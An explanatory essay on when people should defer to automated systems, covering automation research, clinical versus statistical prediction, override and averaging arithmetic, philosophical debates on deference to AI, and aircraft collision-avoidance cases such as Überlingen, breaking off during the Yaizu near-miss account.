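# When people should defer to machines that see more than they do

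## Background on automation and human attention

A driver on a motorway gets a message from a navigation app that traffic has stopped twelve kilometres ahead and that leaving at the next exit will save eighteen minutes. The driver can see perhaps half a kilometre of road, where the cars are moving normally. The app uses speed data from thousands of phones, and the driver accepts its suggestion.

The driver's tap is an approval but hardly a check, because the driver can't see anything that would indicate whether the jam exists. Similar arrangements now exist in aviation, power supply, weather forecasting, medicine, lending and software. A machine senses, predicts or calculates something, and a person who could not have done the same has to approve the result, monitor it, or step in when it goes wrong. Engineers say there is a human in the loop when the machine's output takes effect only after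 a person approves it. Deference means accepting the machine's answer because of its source, without having reached that answer oneself, and an override is a decision to act against it.

When a machine is installed because it sees more than a person, the person still supervises it in case it is wrong. But the more the machine sees that the person can't, the harder it is for the person to catch its mistakes. Philosophers study whether it is rational to defer to a more accurate judge. Psychologists and engineers have mostly studied the more practical question of what happens to people's attention, knowledge and skill when they watch a machine do the work.

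### Situational awareness and how monitoring wears it down

Situational awareness means knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what will happen next. The standard definition comes from the engineer Mica Endsley. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley (2000) divided situational awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. A pilot who reads the altimeter perceives the altitude. Comprehension is realising that the altitude is too low for the valley, and projection is realising that the aircraft will reach the ridge in two minutes.

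People fail to perceive a problem when they stop looking for it or when the machine hides it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives an aviation example of each. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats wrongly set. The crew relied on an automatic warning to catch this mistake, but the warning failed and nobody checked by hand. All but one of the people aboard died. In the other case, a Boeing 747 over the Pacific was gradually losing power in one engine, and the autopilot compensated so well that the pilot did not notice. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

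Comprehension suffers for a different reason. Someone who controls a process has to plan, choose and act, and understanding comes partly from doing those things. Someone who only agrees or disagrees with a controller's actions can skip all three and still appear to be working. The feedback also changes, because a display of the machine's settings replaces the feel of the process. Projection then fails almost automatically, because people who do not know what the machine is doing cannot predict what will happen next.

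The 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, which Endsley analyzes in some detail, shows the levels failing one by one. The crew wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, marked "R" on their chart, and entered "R" into the flight computer. In the computer's database, "R" was a different beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft banked left, away from Cali, and more than a minute passed before the crew noticed. They spent several more minutes working out what had happened, then turned back towards their course, descending the whole time. They knew their altitude, but nothing indicates that they knew how close the terrain was. The display showed their horizontal path as a clear line but did not show the ground below it.

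Endsley also cites a review of major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992, which found that poor situational awareness was a major cause of 88% of those involving human error. That figure deserves some caution because investigators assign causes afterwards, when a crew that flew into a mountain will nearly always seem not to have known where the mountain was. The experiments described later are better evidence because they measure awareness before anyone knows the outcome.

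### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem and predates most of this research. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" in the strict sense of a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one would expect.

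Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove as much of the operator's work as possible. But designers also make errors, and those errors become a major source of operating problems. The operator is also left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection with little thought given to supporting them. In practice, these tasks are watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

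Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill decays without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few movements, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After long enough as a monitor, the experienced operator performs like the inexperienced one. Yet a takeover usually happens because something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

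Taking over from a machine also requires two kinds of knowledge. The first is a long-term understanding of how the plant behaves, which people develop by using it and lose if they don't. Bainbridge noted a worry that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. People have since raised the same worry about medicine. The second is a running picture of what the process is doing right now. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up that picture, but an operator who must take over in seconds doesn't have time to do so.

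Bainbridge argued that people cannot do the operator's job even if they only have to watch and call someone else when needed. Drawing on wartime and post-war research on vigilance, she wrote that even highly motivated people can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour when very little happens in what they are watching. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

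The sharpest of the ironies is that a company installs a computer because it makes a decision better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is deciding well. The computer takes in more dimensions, works faster, and applies more exact criteria. The operator cannot follow the calculation in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to overrule the computer. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

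This last step is strong, but it holds only where checking an answer takes the same ability as producing it. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, a person who can't pick a lock can still tell whether the door is open. How far Bainbridge's argument applies to a given human check therefore depends largely on how much easier it is to check the answer than to find it.

Her remedies were concrete, and several have a cost that designers would rather not pay:

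- Automation should fail obviously. It should also raise an alarm when it is working unusually hard to hold a value steady, since that effort hides a developing fault.
- If a person must monitor the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.
- Operators should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that suggestion is "laughable", they need a simulator.
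- Where a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If nobody can build such a response and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

She also warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Her final irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most spending on training, because the job itself no longer provides any practice.

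### Four failures that are easy to confuse

Researchers have since named several ways people go wrong with automation. The names overlap in ordinary use, so returning to the driver helps to tell them apart.

Automation bias is following a machine's suggestion against other evidence, as when a driver follows a navigation app down a side road despite a "road closed" sign at the turning. The term also covers missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the driver overlooks a closure that the app has not marked. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would never respond to such an alert that way and would only reduce the engine to idle.

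Complacency is a failure to monitor the machine itself. The driver no longer checks whether the app has a signal, because it always does, and may still get home safely for years. Complacency overlaps with the second kind of automation bias, and some researchers would merge the two. The distinction is useful because automation bias concerns how a person uses the machine's answers rather than how closely they monitor the machine.

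Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. A driver ignores a detour suggested by the navigation system but would have taken it if a passenger had suggested it. People also switch off alarms that have often been false, which can be a sensible response to a bad alarm. It counts as aversion only if they would have tolerated the same record from a person. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present through the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She attributed this to the importance of skill to people's status and self-respect, which suggests that people sometimes refuse a machine for reasons other than its accuracy.

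Suppose a driver has followed a phone's directions for forty minutes when the phone dies at a junction, and the driver has no idea which way is north. This is an example of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people respond more slowly and less well when they must take over from automation they were only monitoring. The problem can occur without misplaced trust, since the driver may have been right to accept every instruction.

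### Two experiments on watching and taking over

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

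After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. The constancy seems to have caused the difference. But the effect disappeared when Parasuraman and colleagues removed the steering and fuel tasks and left only monitoring. People then detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So they could monitor the automation, but when they had other tasks, they moved their attention to where it seemed to be needed. This is reasonable until the automation misses something. The result also complicates Bainbridge's picture of the bored watcher, although 30-minute sessions barely reach the limit she had in mind.

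In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris studied how people take over when automation fails. Their participants made car-navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends choices by applying stored rules. The five levels of control ranged from deciding unaided to leaving the decision entirely to the program. When the program failed and everyone had to decide alone, people who had been using full automation took longer. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as people working manually but understood them less well. This loss of understanding was smaller at intermediate levels of control. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Telling operators to pay attention may therefore not solve the problem, since these participants had taken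 in the information but had not actively processed it.

In a follow-up study, Kaber and Endsley looked for a better way to divide work between person and computer. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes drifting towards the centre of a screen, with the work divided in ten different ways. At three random moments in a trial, the computer handed full control back to the student for one minute. In other trials, the screen froze and the students answered questions about what they had been looking at. They eliminated the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer carried it out. They were slower when the computer helped devise the strategy. But the gains in normal operation did not carry over to breakdowns. In the results Endsley presented in 2000, people were slowest to recover when the system had let them queue tasks in advance.

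### Which part of the task the machine takes

These results make "automated or not" look like too crude a question. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It separates four stages at which a machine can take over:

1. Gathering information: the app collects speeds from phones.
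2. Analysing it: the app infers a jam and estimates the delay.
3. Deciding: the app selects the detour.
4. Acting: in a self-driving car, the computer also steers down the exit.

Each stage can be automated to a different degree. At the decision stage, a machine might list options, pick one and act unless a person vetoes it, or act with no person involved. The stages are also fairly independent, so a doctor can choose the treatment after a fully automatic diagnosis, and an automatic pump can deliver a drug that a doctor chose.

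The distinction matters because the harms do not seem to increase evenly with the degree of automation. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It ranked the conditions from least to most automated and measured how closely each outcome followed that ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. With more automation, routine performance rose (0.51), but people performed worse when it broke down and they returned to manual control (−0.34), and their situational awareness fell (−0.29). Workload also tended to fall (−0.24), but that result was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to selecting the action. People appear to think more about a situation when a machine analyses it but leaves them to choose the action.

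Rank correlations give the direction of an effect and how consistent it is, not how much anyone stands to lose. For that a designer needs a further sum. Let *p* be the chance that the automation fails on a given occasion, *G* the gain when it works, and *L* the extra loss when it fails and an unprepared person takes over. Automating pays, on average, when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*.

If the machine fails once in a thousand occasions (*p* = 0.001), the extra loss from a failure, *L*, has to exceed 999 times the routine gain before automation does more harm than good. The loss will never be that large with a navigation app, but it might be with an airliner or a reactor. A lower *p* also raises *L*, because people get less practice and watch less closely when the machine rarely fails.

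Some researchers doubt that laboratory findings of this kind carry over to real control rooms. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning report that human factors models were of little use in predicting performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control. Thirty students eliminating coloured boxes are in a very different situation from a trained crew running a plant they know well. Studies of driving also disagree. Some found that partial automation left drivers with a poorly suited mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving, which led Vasta and Biondi (2025) to pool the results in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. The experiments are a good guide to what can go wrong when a person watches a machine, but estimates of how often it does and how serious the consequences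 are have to come from the particular cockpit, control room or clinic.

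## Whether a more accurate judge should replace your own judgment

Bainbridge's operators had to confirm decisions that a computer made better than they could. Suppose an operator looks at the same readings as the computer and has a reason to reach a different answer, even though the computer has the better record. Psychologists studied this situation before control rooms had computers, because a formula worked out on paper can also be more accurate than the professional who uses it.

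### Formulas, clinicians and the broken leg

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making a forecast from facts about a person. In clinical prediction, a professional thinks the facts over, often with colleagues. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines them, so the same facts always give the same result. About 20 studies had tried both methods by then. After a later correction to one of them, the formula did at least as well as the professionals in every study.

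The earliest of these studies concerned parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 favourable factors applied to each of 3,000 Illinois prisoners, and three prison psychiatrists gave their own opinions. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the tally produced a forecast for every prisoner.

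Meehl also gave the formula's critics their best example. An equation that uses a professor's age, subject and introversion gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who has heard this should overrule the equation, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have shown up in the data behind it.

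Hardly anyone disputes the example, but people disagree about how often real cases resemble it. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, gathered 136 studies on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of them and the professionals in 8, while the other 64 were about even. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% of forecasts correct. In most of the studies, the professionals had all the formula's information and more. If cases like the broken leg were common, that extra information should have given them an advantage. The eight exceptions had no field or profession in common, and the professionals' experience made little difference.

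One reason may be that people see exceptions where there are none. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how Robyn Dawes tricked his colleagues on a graduate admissions committee in Oregon. He told them they would see only applicants whose grades and test scores passed a cut-off, then slipped in some who had fallen below it but had a particular strength that the scores missed. His colleagues did not notice, and they rated none of these applicants high enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cut-off with a special strength, another above it had a comparable one.

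The same chapter reports that experts who saw a formula's answer and could adjust it did worse than the formula alone, though researchers had tested this in only a few contexts. In one experiment, people had to pick the winners of a baseball award after learning that the player whose team finished higher won 70% of the time. Baseball experts did worse than non-experts, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by using it every time.

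Evidence from working professionals supports the same conclusion. Some tools for predicting whether an offender will commit another crime let the assessor change the risk level. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use in structured risk assessments* (2025) covers 21 studies of these overrides. It measures accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher risk level than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with 0.5 equal to a coin toss. Among offenders whose level an assessor had changed, the AUC was 0.674 before the change and 0.593 after it. Part of that drop could be misleading, because a higher risk level can bring closer supervision, which may prevent the crime the assessor feared. In one large Ontario archive, assessors raised the level in 94% of their overrides.

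Professionals sometimes predict better than formulas, particularly in medicine. In one study that Dawes and his co-authors cite, an intensive care doctor who had examined the patients predicted outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II, which used only recorded measurements. The next version of the system beat doctors at predicting who would survive to leave hospital. So a professional's advantage from extra information may be temporary if that information can be added to the formula. A broken leg is still a reason to overrule the formula because it is too rare for anyone to have included it.

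People may also be better at noticing facts than at combining them. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and then rated overall severity. The overall rating had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the same pathologists' nine ratings predicted survival with some success. People can therefore defer to a formula and still use what the professional saw.

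### The arithmetic of an override

Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time and a person 85% of the time on the same yes-or-no questions. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the person is no more likely to be wrong when the machine is wrong than at any other time. In 10,000 cases, the expected numbers are:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 8,075 | 425 |
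| Person wrong | 1,425 | 75 |

Suppose a person and a machine judge the same 10,000 yes-or-no cases. The person is right in 85% of them, the machine is right in 95%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 1,850 cases, and the person is right in 425 of those, about 23%. If the person overrides the machine at every disagreement, their final accuracy is 85%, compared with 95% if they always defer.

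Selective overriding can do better than either. An override gains a right answer in each of the 425 cases where only the person is right and loses one in each of the 1,425 where only the machine is right. Overriding therefore raises accuracy only if the person is more than 1,425 ÷ 425, or about 3.4, times as likely to override when right as when wrong. A person who overrides in 60% of the 425 cases and 10% of the 1,425 raises accuracy to about 96.1%. If those rates are 30% and 10%, overriding slightly lowers accuracy, even though the person is three times as likely to override when right. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 10% of bail judges beat an algorithm when they overrode it, while 90% did worse.

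Unequal costs of error can also justify an override. Suppose a scanner passes a machine part but an inspector thinks it is cracked. If half of all parts are cracked, and each judge is equally accurate on cracked and sound parts, there is a 23% chance that this one is cracked. Scrapping it is worthwhile if a missed crack costs more than about 3.4 times as much as a wasted part. If only one part in a hundred is cracked, the chance falls to 0.3%, and a missed crack has to cost about 330 times as much. That could easily be true of a part for an aircraft engine, and the inspector would then be right to scrap it even knowing that the scanner is almost certainly correct.

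The assumption of independent errors overstates how often a person will be right when the machine is wrong, because hard cases tend to be hard for both. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 members of the public questions on subjects ranging from general knowledge to spotting deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the 952 test questions, and the majority human answer was right on 49.9%. If their errors had been independent, the human majority would have been right and the model wrong on about 15.5% of the questions, but this happened on 8.9%.

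Choosing the right answer every time a person and the model disagreed would still have raised accuracy to 77.8%. The best practical rule, which used the stated confidence of both, reached 69.3%, but the study was too small to show that this gain was real. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, did not solve the problem. On questions where the model had low confidence, this raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points, which could have been chance, when it was wrong.

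These participants were not experts, and newer models may be better at indicating when they are unsure. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports AUC scores of 0.73 for a Sonnet model and 0.68 for a Gemini model, measuring how well each model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among a committee of people scored 0.64. All three are better than chance, but rules for choosing between human and AI answers still captured little of the possible gain on average. The kind of case may be a better guide to which answer to trust. In one set of deception questions, Xu and colleagues' participants tended to catch social manipulation while the model caught technical threats.

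### Averaging two estimates

Some people propose using both judges. Grove and Meehl reply that a dean cannot both admit and reject the same applicant. That is true of yes-or-no decisions, but numerical forecasts can be combined. If one forecast of tomorrow's temperature is 20 degrees and another is 26, a person can settle on 22. Dawes and his co-authors cite a business study that recommended this kind of mixture, "50% model and 50% manager."

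Suppose the better judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10 and the worse judge's 15, and neither judge is systematically too high or too low. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. The weight on the worse judge that gives the smallest typical error is

*w* = (10² − *ρ* × 10 × 15) ÷ (10² + 15² − 2*ρ* × 10 × 15).

With independent errors, *ρ* is zero and *w* is 100 ÷ 325, or about 31%. The average then has a standard deviation of about 8.3, so it beats the better judge working alone. The gain shrinks as the errors become more alike:

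| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the worse judge | Error of the best average | Error of a 50–50 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| 0.67 | 0% | 10.0 | 11.5 |

The worse judge becomes useless when the correlation between the two judges' errors reaches 10/15, or about 0.67. When the better judge is 10 too high, the worse judge is on average *ρ* × 15 too high. At a correlation of 10/15, that is also 10, so moving towards the worse judge brings the estimate no closer to the truth. Above that correlation, the worse judge should get no positive weight. An equal split stops improving on the better judge alone at a correlation of only 0.25.

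Using the formula requires knowing how good each judge is and how much their errors overlap, which people often don't know about a new AI system. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, worked out what someone can safely do without that knowledge. If the AI's accuracy is known, almost any new information in its answer is worth using. If the person knows only that the AI's answers are related to the truth to at least some minimum degree, giving them a small weight is sure to help when the AI's errors tend to run opposite to the person's own. When the errors tend to run in the same direction, a small weight is sure to help only if the AI is better, the person is less accurate, or both. In a large set of forecasting questions, human and AI errors correlated at 0.96, and adding the AI's forecast to a recalibrated human one did not improve it.

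How people combine the answers matters too. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), statistical combinations of independent human and AI judgments do reliably well. When people worked with an AI's output themselves, a meta-analysis of 74 studies found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. It did worse when the AI was the better judge, but better when the person was. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes a finding by Balakrishnan and colleagues that people rely on the algorithm too much when their own information is more valuable and too little when it is less valuable. Someone who combines the two judgments by feel is therefore likely to weight them wrongly.

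### Preemption and the track-record argument

Philosophers had been arguing about the same choice with human experts. Preemption is the view that a better judge's answer should replace your own reasons. It grew out of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, which Linda Zagzebski extended to belief. The total-evidence view is that you should weigh the better judge's answer together with your own reasons, even if you give that answer most of the weight.

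The main case for preemption is the track-record argument. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) states a version that applies to machines. If an authority reliably gets more answers right than you do, you will be right most often if you adopt its answers. If you also weigh your own reasons, you risk pulling the result back towards your less reliable judgment.

For yes-or-no questions, the argument holds up well. The judge who is right 85% of the time and can't tell good overrides from bad ones should always accept the answer of the machine that is right 95% of the time. Weighing both opinions correctly leads to the same answer, because the machine's opinion counts for more. But the two approaches lead to different levels of confidence. In the table of 10,000 cases, the machine is right 99% of the time when the person agrees with it and 77% when the person disagrees. Someone who has set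 their own opinion aside would be 95% confident in both situations, so when they disagree with the machine, they could miss a good reason to order another test.

The argument is weaker for numerical estimates. It assumes that combining the two judgments lowers accuracy, but if the judges' errors are independent, with typical sizes of 10 and 15, even a simple average is more accurate than the better judge alone. Preemption gives the best estimate only when the errors overlap so much that the worse judge has nothing to add, and a better track record isn't enough to establish that.

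Lange reports three older objections and argues that AI strengthens each one. The first is that an authority can miss something a layperson knows, as in the case of the broken leg. Users of a successful AI may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. Second, Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption can trap people in a corrupt community, because they trust its authorities and have set aside the reasons that might have led them to object. Lange adds that an AI may give no sign of hesitation or incoherence to warn them. Third, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy object that preemption cuts people off from the grounds of their own beliefs. For example, a doctor who accepts an AI's opaque diagnosis sets aside her own reasons without getting any others to replace them.

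Preemption has several defenders. Arnon Keren treats it as part of trust. Constantin and Grundmann appeal to "source-sensitive" defeat, which means a reason to doubt the source of one's evidence. On their account, a much better judge's disagreement is a sign that the person has misread the evidence, so the person's own reasons lose their force, leaving little to weigh. Defenders can also reply to the first objection that an expert has usually considered a layperson's reasons already, so adding them again would count them twice.

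That reply works for a symptom the machine has recorded but fails for one it never received. Lackey's objection seems to apply equally to the rival view, since a corrupt community can also give its members bad evidence to weigh. The objection from Jäger and Dormandy depends on what the person wants. A patient who needs only a correct diagnosis loses little by accepting it without reasons, but a doctor who must catch the system's next mistake may lose a lot.

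### Lange's four grounds for withholding deference

Lange proposes a total-evidence account in which the user defers to a proven AI by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference on any of four grounds:

1. Domain mismatch: the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
2. Signs of unreliability: there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A conflicting authority: a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
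4. Novel evidence: the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

If none of these applies, the user defers. If the user has something new, Lange allows them either to ask the AI for an updated assessment or to weigh their own reasons against its conclusion. He thinks this keeps experts in practice, gives human control a purpose beyond assigning responsibility, and explains why it can be reasonable to distrust an unproven system. He thinks few current AI systems meet the standard for default deference, although some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

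In practice, this is closer to preemption than the name suggests. Preemption, as Lange defines it, applies only to a recognised authority within a domain. A careful defender of preemption would already refuse to defer outside that domain or to a system known to be unreliable, and could accept that a second authority reopens the question. The main difference is therefore how novel evidence is treated, and even there Lange's rule specifies when to stop deferring but not how much weight to give each side. In ordinary cases, where there are no grounds to stop deferring, the user's opinion has no effect on the answer, whereas a forecaster following the averaging rule would always give it a fixed weight.

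This also weakens the claim about skill. If the grounds for overriding the machine seldom apply, the expert spends most days accepting its answers and watching for exceptions, which is close to the monitoring job that Bainbridge thought people could not do.

### Whether users can recognise the grounds

People struggle to judge a system separately on each task it performs. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) had 611 people predict how much water two fictional crops would need and let them delegate each prediction to an AI. Participants had a helpful rule of thumb for the easy crop but had to work out the hard one themselves. When the AI made systematic errors on the hard crop, people delegated less on the easy one, although the AI's predictions for it were still the best possible. Systematic errors on the easy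 crop could make them delegate more on the hard one. Neither change made sense, because the two tasks were unrelated. A specialist might do better with a familiar tool, but a supplier could at least write down and display the domain in which its system has been validated.

It is hard for one person to see signs that a system is unreliable. Suppose a system's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, and a user checks the outcomes of 100 cases. A user who treats ten or more errors as a warning has about a 55% chance of noticing the fall, and about a 3% chance of a false alarm if accuracy is still 95%. Many users never learn the outcomes of 100 cases. A hospital or manufacturer that pools thousands of outcomes can detect such a fall much more reliably.

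The other two grounds are harder to define, as an invented case in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) shows. A 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced doctor, prefers no treatment and close monitoring. The system has been in routine use for more than five years and performs about as well as human clinicians. The clinical guidelines do not settle which option is right.

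The question is within the system's domain, and nothing suggests that the system is malfunctioning. Dr Parker might count as the conflicting authority, but then any disagreement with an equally good doctor would suspend deference, and the default would make no difference. However, if Dr Parker and the system perform equally well, the system may not be an authority for Dr Parker at all. A second doctor would help only if that doctor's errors were reasonably independent of both Dr Parker's and the system's.

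Dr Parker may also have evidence the system lacks, because the patient is worried about bleeding after bad experiences with blood thinners, and the system may have no way of recording that worry. But its designers built it to adjust its advice for patients at high risk of bleeding, so it may already have taken the medical history into account. If it has, Dr Parker would give that history too much weight by counting it again as a reason to override the advice. The patient's fear is different because it bears partly on which risk the patient would rather take, and a record of accurate predictions cannot settle which risk a patient should prefer. Pozzi and colleagues argue that the doctor and the system may both be partly right, and that clinicians need not settle every disagreement by deciding who has more authority.

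The broken leg is an easy case because the fact is certain, its effect is obvious, and the equation plainly leaves it out. A doctor's impression that a patient "looks unwell" may have none of these advantages. Designers could make it easier to tell what a system leaves out by showing which facts it used. Dr Parker could then check whether they included the old bleeding before deciding whether to override the system.

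## Aircraft collision avoidance, where pilots must obey the machine

Dr Parker could ask a colleague or look up the patient's history before overriding the AI system. When a collision-avoidance system orders an airline pilot to climb, the other aircraft is about half a minute away, and the system is designed for a climb that begins within five seconds. International rules require the pilot to obey, even if an air traffic controller has just given the opposite instruction. The rules became this strict only after a collision that killed 71 people.

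### How TCAS decides who climbs

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, is a computer on board an airliner that works independently of ground controllers. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically with their altitude. TCAS uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance and direction, and how fast it is approaching. It can follow traffic up to 40 nautical miles ahead, but it cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

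The main quantity it calculates is the time left until the two aircraft are closest:

time to closest approach = range ÷ closing speed.

Two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots (nautical miles per hour) would meet in 24 seconds (6 ÷ 900 of an hour). At 300 knots, they would meet in 72 seconds.

The formula is misleading when aircraft close slowly. Two aircraft half a mile apart on nearly parallel tracks might be closing at only 30 knots. The formula then gives a full minute, but a slight turn by either aircraft could bring them together much sooner. In such cases TCAS uses a fixed distance instead, according to the FAA, the US aviation regulator. TCAS also tests whether the aircraft will be too close in height, and issues an order only if both tests indicate a conflict.

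At cruising altitude, the crew first hears "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before closest approach. They should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet. At about 35 seconds, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory" of "climb, climb" or "descend, descend", which is an order despite its name. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other to descend. The pilot normally disconnects the autopilot and climbs or descends by hand at 1,500 feet per minute. If that is not enough, a second order raises the rate to 2,500.

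### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying north over Lake Constance, on the southern border of Germany. A Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board was flying west. Both were at about 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed at right angles. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders, the radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

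A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years, so the controller was working alone at two screens on two radio frequencies. He was also busy with a delayed Airbus and a faulty telephone system. The visual alert that would have warned him of the conflict about two and a half minutes ahead was off for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe got a warning and tried to phone him eleven times, but could not reach him.

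| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | |
| 43 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS orders a descent, and the pilot obeys | TCAS orders a climb as the crew begins to descend | Finishes the instruction |
| 29 | Descending | Acknowledges the controller and keeps descending | Repeats the instruction |
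| 22 | TCAS orders a faster descent, and the pilot obeys | Descending | |
| 13 | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | Descending | Does not hear the report |
| 8 | Descending | TCAS orders a faster climb, but the descent continues | Dealing with the Airbus |

When TCAS issued its orders, the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots. They collided 36 seconds later, as that distance and speed would predict. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so sending it down would keep the two paths from crossing.

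The Tupolev crew noticed the contradiction. A copilot who had no official duties on that flight said, "It says climb." The captain, an instructor, replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "Descend?" The controller then repeated his instruction, which ended the discussion. He also told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

The controller could not see TCAS's orders on his screen. His radar picture refreshed every twelve seconds, so the Boeing's descent did not show up until eight seconds before the collision, when he was dealing with the Airbus. The pilots could see the other aircraft's lights, but at night and at that height they could not judge its altitude or path. The BFU concluded that a pilot had "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give."

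The crew's guidance and training help explain the captain's choice. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order, but it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. International guidance left pilots free to use their "best judgement". The crew had studied TCAS in a classroom and in a parked aircraft but had never practised with it in a simulator. The BFU thought they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

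### The near miss over Japan and the new rule

Something very similar had happened seventeen months earlier. EUROCONTROL's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), a bulletin from the European air traffic organisation, describes how a controller in Japan realised that a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 were on a collision course. He told the 747 to descend just as its TCAS ordered a climb. The DC-10's TCAS ordered a descent and its crew obeyed, but the 747's captain followed the controller's instruction to descend.

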